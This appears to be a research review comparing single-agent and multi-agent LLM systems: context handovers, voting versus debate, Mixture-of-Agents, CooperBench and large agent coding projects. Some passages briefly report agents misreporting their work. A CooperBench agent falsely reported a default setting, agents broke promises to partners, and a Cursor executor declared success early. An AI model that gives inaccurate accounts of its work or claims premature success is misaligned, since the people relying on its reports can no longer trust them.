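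In the split system, each agent handled five transactions, then wrote a note with the balance, all open holds and the last 12 transactions. Anchan and Sen found that a single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with over 36,000. To estimate how much a handover increased failures, they ran the same five transactions with the full history and with only a note. The estimated increase was 0.036, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so the true increase could be close to zero or several times larger than the estimate.

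From these measurements, they calculated that splitting should work better for ledgers with ten or more transactions. They then compared both systems on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. The first four columns of results leave out the fee steps, because a fee depends on the balance and any earlier mistake makes it wrong too.

| Transactions | Predicted, one agent | Predicted, split | Observed, one agent | Observed, split | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, split |
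|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 61% | 50% | 69% | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 1% | 27% | 6% | 24% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 7% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 10% |

Splitting did better at all three lengths, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. The predictions were within nine points of the results. This is good evidence that a fresh context can be worth the handover, but weaker evidence for the crossover. The shortest ledgers had 20 transactions, twice the predicted crossover, and the uncertainty in that prediction ranged from 6 to 27 transactions. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of their analysis after all the runs had finished.

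Both systems had the same limit of 512 output tokens per step. The split system wrote about twice as many tokens as the single agent on the shortest ledgers, mostly in its notes, and about the same number on the longest. But the single agent included its whole history in every call, so it read about 2 million tokens per 100-transaction ledger, ten times as many as the split system. Splitting was therefore more accurate and probably cheaper for this task.

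These results come from a single small model on low reasoning effort, and the decline won't be equally steep in every setting. In an earlier trial, Anchan and Sen gave the same model arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Its rate of wrong answers was 5.5% with almost no extra text and 6.0% with the most, but the share of replies missing the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. Whether accuracy falls as context grows can therefore depend on whether such replies count as failures.

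### What workers leave out

The bookkeeping agents could identify exactly what the next agent would need. In many tasks a worker can't do this, because a fact becomes important only when compared with one that another worker has found.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, tested this by planting 73 numerical contradictions in collections of legal documents. For example, two files might give different revenue figures for the same company. The agents had to write a report on anything suspicious. In one version a single agent did everything, and in another an orchestrator had to assign separate groups of documents to workers and couldn't read any itself. The researchers ran three models twice on each of 11 tasks, with about the same spending in each version.

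The teams came across both halves of a contradiction in 68.7% of cases, compared with 50.2% for single agents, but flagged only 13.2% of the contradictions, compared with 16.2%. That small difference in detection could easily be chance. The loss at the handover is much clearer. Of the 301 pairs of conflicting figures that the workers had collectively read, the workers' reports included both figures in only 106 cases.

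The results also depended on whether the same worker had read both figures. When one worker had read both, the teams flagged 34.2% of the contradictions, and single agents flagged 22.5% of the same ones. When different workers had read them, the teams flagged 10.0% and single agents 18.9%. Zhang and colleagues sorted the cases afterward, so part of the difference may be because some contradictions were easier to find. Still, the results suggest that a planner should give documents that need comparing to the same worker.

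In a third version, the orchestrator could delegate or read the documents itself, and it flagged 24.2%, the best result of the three. Delegation can explain only part of this result, because the two GPT models started workers in fewer than half of their runs, and those workers almost never reported both figures. But Claude Haiku 5.5 used workers in every run, and its detection rate rose from 15.8% to 30.1%.

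### A million steps without an error

If a handover loses no information, a task can be split as finely as possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1=1{,}048{,}575$ moves. Reasoning models that try to write out the whole solution usually succeed with up to five or six disks, but fail almost completely with more.

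Each agent in their system makes one move, in a single model call. Its prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the position of every disk. It returns the next move and the new position, which are all the next agent needs from it. The strategy leaves the agent little to decide. If the previous move wasn't of the smallest disk, the agent moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

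An error rate of one in 1,000 would still ruin the run, with about 1,000 wrong moves expected. So the system samples several answers for each move, and an answer wins when it is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong answers agree, which is the worst case, the chance of completing $s$ moves without an error is

$$p_{\text{full}}=\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

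With $p=0.999$ and a million moves, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect run and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Adding one vote to the lead makes a wrong decision about 1,000 times less likely, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but the model repeatedly made errors at some positions, and one move took 18 votes. To limit these repeated errors, the system discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Error rates rose to around 10% in answers longer than about 700 tokens, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive. Meyerson and colleagues completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and a required lead of three votes.

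The run shows that voting on very small steps can keep a process accurate for far longer than a single model call could. It gives little evidence about planning, because the researchers supplied both the strategy and the split. They chose a puzzle that a few lines of code would solve instantly so that they could test following a plan separately from devising one. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, agents also wrote the splits themselves and voted on them. They solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones, though running ordinary code would also solve these problems.

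Few tasks have such a clean handover. In Anchan and Sen's model, the chance of success over $L$ single-step agents can't exceed $e^{-(L-1)h}$, however good the voting is, where $h$ measures how much each handover lowers this limit. With the ledger's $h$ of 0.02, the limit is below 14% at 101 steps. For a million steps, $h$ must be about one in a million, which is realistic only if agents can pass on the complete state of the task. A program's files and test results come fairly close to this, but they usually leave out the reasons behind the design.

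### What separates the two sides

A theoretical result by Tang and colleagues looks like a direct contradiction of Tran and Kiela. As Anchan and Sen describe it, Tang and colleagues prove that a team's relative advantage grows with both the depth of a task (the number of steps, $d$) and its width (how much each step demands, $w$), and that it grows without limit in depth. A single agent gets a step right with probability $\sigma=u^w$, and the whole task with probability $\sigma^d$. In the team, $N$ agents attempt every step independently and a selector picks out a correct answer, if there is one, with probability $r$. The team's chance of success is

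$$\left[r\left(1-(1-\sigma)^N\right)\right]^d.$$

With $u=0.98$ and $w=5$, $\sigma$ is about 0.90. Over 20 steps, the single agent succeeds 13% of the time. Three agents per step with $r=0.98$ succeed 66% of the time, but they make 60 attempts to the single agent's 20. The calculation allows the single agent no retries and assumes that copies of a model make independent mistakes. It also assumes that the single agent's accuracy doesn't fall as its context grows and that the workers lose nothing in handovers, so the advantage comes entirely from repeated attempts at each step rather than from splitting the task.

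Once the budgets are equal, the main disagreement is about whether a single agent gets worse as its context fills up. Tran and Kiela's argument rests on the assumption that it doesn't, which is roughly true for questions as short as theirs. Meyerson and colleagues assume that it does, and Anchan and Sen's measurements confirm this for one small model. Splitting helps when fresh contexts save more accuracy than the handovers lose, so the answer can depend on the model as well as the task. If a new model's accuracy declined half as fast in the ledger example, and each handover still lowered accuracy by 0.02, single-step agents would start to do better at 42 transactions instead of 22.

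## Several agents answering the same problem

In voting and debate, every agent works on the whole problem instead of a part of it. In a vote, the system returns the most common answer, while in a debate the agents first read one another's answers and revise their own. Many of the mathematics gains credited to multi-agent systems come from these two methods. Most of the benefit seems to come from having several answers, and little or none from discussing them.

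### How debate works

Later studies usually test the version of debate from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Copies of one model answer a question independently. Each agent then receives the others' full answers and is asked to update its own, using them as additional information. After one or more rounds, the agents have usually agreed, and a majority vote settles any remaining disagreement.

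In one example, the agents must count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent sets up the wrong equation, tries a few values and answers 225. The second finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. After reading this solution, the first agent accepts the 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. In the next round, it reads the second agent's reply and switches to 595, the correct total.

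Du and colleagues used GPT-3.5, with three agents and two rounds, on 100 problems of each kind.

| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One agent that reviews its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Vote among three agents | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate among three agents | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Debate scored 14.8 percentage points higher than a single agent on arithmetic and 8 points higher on GSM8K. It beat voting by 12.8 points on arithmetic, a little over two standard errors, and by 4 points on GSM8K, which could easily be chance. Debate also made at least twice as many model calls as voting. The arithmetic problems were expressions such as 12+15×21+0−3×27, which an agent that can run code would hardly ever get wrong.

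Debate can reach an answer that no agent started with, which a vote can't. In one example, the problem asks how long a 200 GB download takes at 2 GB per minute if it stops 40% of the way through for a 20-minute restart, then begins again from zero. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes, and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's attempt, ChatGPT found the correct answer, 160.

### Voting without the debate

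*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured how much of debate's gain comes from the discussion by comparing debate with a vote on the agents' initial answers. The experiments used five agents on seven benchmarks with each of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, giving 14 model-benchmark pairs.

| | Arithmetic, Qwen | GSM8K, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | GSM8K, Llama | Average of all 14 pairs |
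|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 81.4% | 87.1% | 73.2% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| Vote over five answers | 99.0% | 94.0% | 89.0% | 87.3% | 74.7% |
| Debate, two rounds | 76.0% | 88.7% | 82.0% | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| Debate, three rounds | 67.0% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 79.3% | 69.5% |
| Debate, five rounds | 67.0% | 83.3% | 85.0% | 78.0% | 69.1% |

A plain vote over the agents' first answers gains 7.6 points over a single answer. After two rounds of debate, the gain falls to 4.5 points. Longer debates reduced the gain further, on average.

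Almost all of this loss comes from mathematics. On the four mathematics pairs, the vote averaged 92.3% and two-round debate 81.5%. On the other ten, which cover medicine, formal logic, common sense and human preferences, the two methods were within a tenth of a point of each other. A likely reason is that agents that make different mistakes in a calculation rarely reach the same wrong number, so two matching answers are usually right. On a question with four options, wrong answers match much more often. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compared ways of ending a debate and found a similar split, with voting doing better on reasoning tasks and requiring a consensus doing better on knowledge tasks.

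With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, debate's disadvantage on GSM8K nearly disappeared: it scored 94.0%, compared with 94.3% for the vote.

### When discussion raises or lowers accuracy

Discussion changes answers in both directions. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability $u$, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability $v$. If a share $p$ of the agents is right before the round, the share afterwards is

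$$p'=p+(1-p)u-pv.$$

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that accuracy $p$ rises only if it is below $u/(u+v)$, where $u$ is the chance that a wrong agent switches to the right answer and $v$ is the chance that a right agent switches to a wrong one. With $u=0.2$ and $v=0.05$, this threshold is 80%. An accuracy of 67% rises to $0.67+0.066-0.0335$, or about 70%, while an accuracy of 90% falls to $0.90+0.02-0.045$, or 87.5%. Accuracy falls in the second case because right agents outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so more agents switch from right to wrong than the reverse, even though each wrong agent is four times as likely to switch. Each further round at the same rates closes a quarter of the remaining gap to 80% for both groups.

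Real agents don't have a fixed $u$ and $v$, because their decisions depend on what their peers say. If each agent copies a random peer with probability $c$, a wrong agent becomes right with probability $cp$, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $c(1-p)$. The expected gain, $(1-p)cp$, equals the expected loss, $pc(1-p)$, so the average accuracy doesn't change. Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that update their beliefs by counting their peers' answers, and in their experiments the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round. Their proof leaves out the content of the arguments, though, and discussion can raise accuracy if right answers come with more convincing reasoning than wrong ones.

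The advantage of debate may be small. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of other models' answers. When three agents all started with the right verdict, they kept it. When they disagreed, wrong peers swayed the correct agent in 35–40% of cases, and debate was slightly less accurate than a single agent (87.0% compared with 87.8%). In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time, and a debate's success depended on whether agents could overturn a wrong majority. If they usually can't, debate mostly produces the same answer as a vote, which takes less computation.

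Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, studied when agents change their minds. They made agents answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Of the Qwen3.5-9B agents that later changed their answer, 65% already gave the new one at this point, compared with 22% when agents reconsidered without seeing any peers. Much of the reasoning that agents write in a debate may therefore justify a choice they have already made, although their peers' reasoning influenced them more than their peers' bare answers did.

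Choi and colleagues also used the answer key to lock every correct answer in place, so that debate could never mislead an agent that was right and $v$ was zero. After five rounds, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 82.9% across the seven benchmarks, six points above the vote. The closest substitute without the answer key was to favour the majority's answer from the previous round, which raised two-round debate to 76.3%, just below the plain vote's 76.9%.

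### Why agreement after a debate is weak evidence

The agents' average accuracy can stay the same while their vote gets worse. If five agents are each right with probability 0.67 and make independent errors, a majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.67^{\,j}\,0.33^{\,5-j}\approx 0.795.$$

Now suppose that all five adopt the answer of one randomly chosen agent. Each is still right 67% of the time, but so is the vote. A standard way to express this loss is the effective number of independent voters,

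$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho},$$

where $K$ is the number of agents and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent voters, and with a correlation of 0.9 only 1.1.

Batra and colleagues found that three debating agents provided little more than one independent opinion. On questions without numerical answers, debate still beat a vote by about one point with two of their three models. But it also raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with letting the agents reconsider alone. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured a larger effect with five copies of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Debating agents were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. If unanimity is used as a sign of reliability, it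 is therefore better to take the vote before the agents talk.

Larger groups have the same problem. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested teams of ten identical agents on harder versions of GSM8K and MMLU, the exam from which MMLU-Pro derives. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the worst case, the share of problems that at least one agent answered correctly was 32.3 percentage points higher than the share the final vote got right. Agents conformed heavily even when each saw only two peers. Debate was no more accurate than having each agent reconsider alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

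A system can also skip the debate and use those tokens to generate more answers for a vote. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, debate scored 56.7% on MMLU-Pro with about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% with about 14,000. The difference in accuracy could be chance, but the vote used over a quarter fewer tokens.

### Mixture-of-Agents

Mixture-of-Agents has a model combine the answers, so it also works for essays, advice and programs, where a plain vote doesn't. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang et al., 2024), six open models each answer a request. In a second layer, the same six models each receive all six answers and are told to assess them critically and write one better reply. A single model then combines the second layer's replies in the same way to produce the final answer, for a total of 13 calls.

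The main test of Mixture-of-Agents was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4-based judge compares a system's replies to 805 typical requests with GPT-4's replies. After a correction for length, Mixture-of-Agents had a win rate of 65.1% against GPT-4, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o.

On the MATH benchmark, the weaker models' scores rose sharply. Mixtral-8x22B scored 28.2% alone and 53.4% when it combined the six models' answers. It may have gained mainly by adopting better models' answers, since WizardLM, one of the six, scored 54.4% alone. The best result with any model in the final position was 58.4%, four points above WizardLM. Wang and colleagues didn't compare this with a vote among the models.

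"Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities" compares six different models in the first layer with six answers from one model. On AlpacaEval, the six models scored 61.3% and the single model 56.7%. However, the 56.7% matches the score the paper lists for Qwen1.5-110B as the only source of answers. With WizardLM as the only source, the listed score is 63.8%, higher than that of the six different models.

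In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether combining answers from different models works better than combining several answers from one model. Combining six answers from WizardLM scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 59.1% for combining answers from six different models. They then tried 13 mixtures of three small models, one for general use, one for code and one for mathematics. The table includes CRUX, a benchmark in which models predict the inputs and outputs of short Python functions.

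| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for the task, one answer | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Best model for the task, several answers combined | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

On code and mathematics, every mixture did worse than a single answer from the specialist, partly because the general model wrote the final answer for all the mixtures. That accounts for one to two points of their deficit against the bottom row. Combining the mathematics model's own answers barely helped, although its short context limited it to three.

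Choosing the best model requires knowing the type of question in advance. When Li and colleagues pooled the three benchmarks and sampled the same model for every question, the best mixture scored only slightly higher, at 60.0% versus 59.7%.

Mixture-of-Agents also did badly in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on MMLU-Pro, where it scored 7.2 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens (95% interval: 2.8 to 11.8 points below). For questions with short, checkable answers, taking a vote seems safer than asking a small model to merge the answers.

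### Where communication can help

Combining answers from different models can help if the models are about equally good and make different mistakes. Across more than 70 sets of first-layer answers, Li and colleagues found that higher quality and greater diversity both improved the result, but quality mattered more. When they added a second model to a combination of 30 Qwen2-7B answers on MMLU, accuracy rose by about two points if the second model was equally accurate and fell by more than 1.5 points if it was five points weaker.

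Du and colleagues got an encouraging result from pairing different models, but on only 20 GSM8K problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two solved 17 by debating. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that weaker partners can also harm a debate. In *SLMJury*, the best debate between different models scored 84.5%, three points below its strongest member alone.

Communication is easier to justify when each agent holds evidence that the others lack. If all agents have the same question and the same documents, their messages can't add information, for the reason Tran and Kiela gave about splitting. A vote among agents with partial evidence can fail completely, because the evidence they have in common may favour the wrong answer.

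Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built such a case, in which five agents choose among four candidates. The facts that every agent sees favour a wrong candidate, while the facts divided among them favour the right one. Debate led to the right choice 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote over 30 answers that used about the same number of tokens. Both did worse than random guessing, which would score 25%, while one agent with all the facts scored 92.5%. All the debating agents disclosed their private facts in only 6% of cases. This was one small model on an artificial task, but the result suggests that dividing evidence among agents makes sense only when one agent can't hold it all, and that the agents need explicit instructions to report what they know.

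An outside check can help by blocking bad changes. Suppose that $u=0.2$ and $v=0.05$ as before, but an agent may change its program only if the new version passes a set of tests. If 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones pass, $u$ becomes 0.19 and $v$ becomes 0.01. The threshold rises from 80% to 95%, so discussion can now improve agents that are already fairly accurate. A single agent could also use the same tests on its own revisions.

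*DIANOIA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. Agents with different instructions propose solutions, a sandbox runs them where possible, and other agents review the results before a final agent writes the answer. On the MBPP coding tasks, the system matched its strongest rival with about a fifth of the tokens. Tripling the number of reviewers raised accuracy only from 84.6% to 85.8%, while token use rose by a factor of 2.6.

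Discussion should help on hard competition mathematics, because most first answers are wrong and there are few right ones for agents to abandon. Voting may help less, since the most common answer is often wrong. Jiang and colleagues included debate in their 2026 tests on 190 such problems. GPT-OSS:120B solved 58 problems with debate and 39 with one direct answer, a gain of a little over two standard errors. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite solved 44 with debate and 45 with one direct answer.

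The researchers' own system, Agent Q-Mix, solved at least 35 more problems than ordinary debate with either model. That lead is too large to be chance, so the way agents communicate may matter a great deal on hard problems, although Agent Q-Mix's specialist instructions could explain part of the lead. The comparison did not include a vote among independent attempts by the same model, so it is unclear whether communication helped more than extra attempts would have.

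## Many agents working on one code base

Several agents can work on one program at once, but their changes have to fit together. In early 2026, 16 agents wrote a C compiler that can build the Linux kernel, and several hundred wrote a basic web browser. Neither project had a single-agent version for comparison. In a controlled test on much smaller jobs, two agents that each built one feature succeeded about half as often as one agent that built both. The two agents could message each other but couldn't run their combined code.

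### How agents share a project

Most software projects keep their code in Git, a program that records each set of changes (a commit) and can combine changes from several people. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes a simple way for agents to use it, developed for the compiler project at Anthropic:

1. Each agent copies the shared code into its own container, an isolated environment where unfinished work can't disturb the other agents.
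2. The agent claims a task by adding a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder of current tasks. If two agents claim the same task, Git forces the second to choose another.
3. When the work is done, the agent fetches the other agents' changes, merges them with its own, uploads the result and deletes its claim.
4. A new session starts in a fresh container, with an empty context.

There is no orchestrator, and the agents don't send each other messages. An agent starting a new session learns the state of the project from the code, the test suite and notes from earlier sessions. The agents also get their tasks from the test suite, since each can pick a different failing test and try to make the code pass it.

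To merge two agents' work, Git compares both versions with the one they started from. If the agents changed different parts of a file, Git keeps both changes. If the changes overlap, Git reports a conflict, and someone has to decide what the code should be. Carlini's agents often ran into conflicts but could usually resolve them.

Even a merge without conflicts can produce a broken program. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that both changed how a program loads images. One added a step to rotate photos upright, and the other added a step to crop them. They agreed that rotation should come first, and both expected a clean merge. Git reported no conflict, but the rotation step was missing from the merged code, so a test found an image with its width and height swapped. In another case, the agents exchanged no messages, and the merged program crashed on loading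 because two of its files each needed the other to load first.

Only a test of the merged program reveals such faults. Carlini's agents could run that test whenever they fetched the others' changes, but the agents in CooperBench could not, because nobody merged their work until they had finished.

### Two agents, two features

CooperBench has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task consists of two features to add to the same version of a library. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote a joint solution for each pair to confirm that the two are compatible. In 77% of tasks, though, the reference solutions for the two features conflict, so the agents need to coordinate.

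In the team version, two agents work in separate containers, and each sees only its own feature. Each can take up to 100 actions and has a tool for messaging the other. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes. If a plain Git merge fails, they try keeping both sides of each conflict, then use a small model trained to repair trivial conflicts. They run the tests for both features on the merged code. In the solo version, one agent builds both features. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

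| Model | One agent builds both | Two agents build one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% |

Across the five models, the pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than the single agents. The gap for GPT-5 was more than seven standard errors, although the tasks aren't fully independent because many share a feature. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

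Weak programming explains only part of these failures. According to the abstract of Khatua and colleagues' later conference version, the best models failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone. The agents solved three in ten tasks, while pairs of human developers solved nine in ten under the same constraints, so the tasks can be split.

On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added a feature, some decline was inevitable because more features had to work. But if every feature had the same independent chance of success, the rates would have fallen only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four, so coordination probably got harder too.

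Messages between agents barely helped, although agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on them. With GPT-5, messages raised the share of tasks solved after a plain Git merge from 13.9% to 20.4%, but after the extra merging steps the share was 27.9% with or without them. Messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines, but the researchers could often fix those conflicts afterwards.

In one failed task, two agents exchanged ten messages, totalling over 3,000 words, without noticing a mistake about a default setting. They were working on Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates, and extending its function that groups items by a shared value. One agent was adding an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different, which should be off by default. The other was adding an option to reverse the order. Their messages were mostly about which lines each would edit. To avoid a conflict, the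 second agent added both options, and it reported that the "CA"/"ca" option was on by default.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. In 42%, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26% communication broke down, such as when a direct question went unanswered. Successful pairs tended to be more specific. Merge conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent sent a plan in its first turn, and in 51.5% of the other runs.

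The agents may have focused so much on line numbers partly because of their prompt. Khatua and colleagues instructed them to prevent merge conflicts and specify exact files and lines, but gave much less guidance on agreeing how the features should behave. They had revised the prompt repeatedly to fix failures they observed, with only marginal gains. The agents also could not check a partner's claim that some code was in place. CooperBench's documentation now includes an option to share code through Git, which makes the test more like a real project. However, the conference version of the paper lists trouble with such tools as another cause of failure.

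A team may still be worthwhile when one agent can't do the job. *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark that enforces separate roles, found that teams helped where single agents struggled and hurt where single agents already did well. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from tests that included SWE-bench Verified.

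### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Carlini's compiler was a much larger job than any in CooperBench. The agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, had to write it from scratch in Rust, without internet access. Carlini specified a few aspects of the design and left the rest to the agents.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000 in total. The average session read about a million tokens and cost about $10, and each of the compiler's 100,000 lines cost about 20 cents. The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three types of processor, as well as the database programs SQLite, Postgres and Redis. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites, and it can compile and run the game Doom.

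Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Test programs had to print only a few lines, because long output would fill the agents' context. Agents could also spend hours running tests, so a fast option ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same selection every time, so it could recognize when it had broken something, and the selection differed between agents so that together they covered everything. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added an automatic check on every commit.

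Parallel work was easy while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. After that, each agent could take a different small open-source program and try to get it to compile. Progress stalled on the Linux kernel because it was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to let the agents work in parallel again. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the selected files. If it failed, recompiling some of those files with GCC narrowed down the search. This let different agents find and fix bugs in different files. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding these pairs required further searching.

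Some agents had special jobs, such as removing duplicate code, speeding up the compiler, criticizing the design or writing documentation. The compiler still relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy. The programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all of GCC's optimizations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed, and new features and fixes often broke something else.

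Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner concluded that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates the writing of code.

### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes a code editor, tried a much larger team, with hundreds of agents working at once. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) reports that the agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser, in about 1,000 files. Lin doesn't give a cost in dollars, but Cursor's experiments used trillions of tokens.

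Lin's follow-up post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains how Cursor arrived at its final design. It discarded several others along the way:

| Scheme | Why Cursor dropped it |
|---|---|
| Equal agents claim tasks in one shared file, which they lock while using it | Agents kept or forgot locks, and 20 agents did the work of one to three |
| The same file without locks, but a write fails if the file has changed | Less waiting, but still confusion, and agents avoided hard tasks |
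| A planner, then an executor that directs workers, then a judge | The slowest worker held up each round, and plans couldn't adapt |
| One executor that plans and directs continuously | It had too many duties, stopped starting workers and declared success early |
| An integrator that checks and merges all work | Hundreds of workers had to wait for one agent |

Carlini's 16 agents also claimed tasks, without the same trouble. One likely reason is that each claim was a separate small file, so an agent didn't have to lock a list that the other agents needed.

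In Cursor's final design, a root planner divides the project but writes no code. It can hand a large part to a subplanner, which can divide it again. Each worker completes a single task in its own copy of the code, without communicating with other workers. It then sends its planner a report of what it did, including any concerns or departures from the plan. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour and made 10 million tool calls in a week.

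Lin also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, one typo could halt the whole project, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Without the rule, the code was rarely error-free, but the number of errors stayed small and steady. A project run this way needs a final clean-up before release.

The browser was a research project, and Lin expected imperfections. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) noted that its automated checks were failing and that it had no build instructions at first, but he later got a working build. Lin's first post also describes a three-week conversion of Cursor's own code from one interface library to another, which added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The converted code passed Cursor's early checks but still needed careful review. In another project, a single long-running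 agent made video rendering 25 times faster, and Cursor had already merged that code for release.

### Rebuilding SQLite

In July 2026, Cursor compared its earlier design with a new one (Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*). It gave both teams of agents the 835-page manual for SQLite, a widely used database program, and asked them to write a working version in Rust. The agents had no access to the internet or SQLite's source code, and they did not know about the test suite that would score them. Each pair of runs used the same models and time limit.

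After four hours, the new design scored between 73% and 85% with four combinations of models, while the old one scored between 11% and 77%. All four new runs eventually reached 100%. The runs with Grok 4.5 show how badly the old design could go wrong:

| Runs with Grok 4.5 | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in about the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 when Lin stopped the run | Under 1,000 in four hours |
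| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |
| Score | Stopped before two hours | 80% after four hours |

The old team was far busier, but much of its activity was agents interfering with each other and redoing work. Three of its 54 packages were for SQL because planners had unknowingly duplicated each other's designs.

The new design addresses each of these problems. Planners make the design decisions and record them in shared documents, and no two planners may decide the same question. When workers' changes conflict, a neutral agent resolves the conflict, because workers tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. An agent can flag a file that has grown too large, which blocks further changes to it until another agent splits it. Agents may also break core code deliberately if they leave a comment explaining why. The resulting errors lead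 other agents to the comment, so they can update their own code.

The new teams also wrote much shorter programs. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, both designs eventually passed every test, but the old one produced 64,305 lines of database code and the new one 9,908.

The cost depended mostly on which model did the routine work. With GPT-5.5 in every role, the run cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. With Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker, it cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers, and the quality was similar. Cursor sells Composer, so it has an interest in this result. But the cost gap is large, and the comparison between old and new designs doesn't depend on it.

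### What the missing comparison leaves open

These projects show that many agents can build a large program together, but they can't show that a single agent would have done worse with the same number of tokens.

A fair comparison with a single agent would be easy to design for the compiler, because every session began with an empty context and learned about the project from its files. One agent could have run 2,000 sessions in a row, which at the same pace would have taken about 32 weeks instead of two. The time saved is the most convincing benefit of using 16 agents. A single agent might have needed fewer sessions, since it would have had no conflicts to resolve and no teammates overwriting its fixes. The choice of model also mattered. Carlini had tried the same project with Opus 4.5, which couldn't produce a compiler that handled any large real program.

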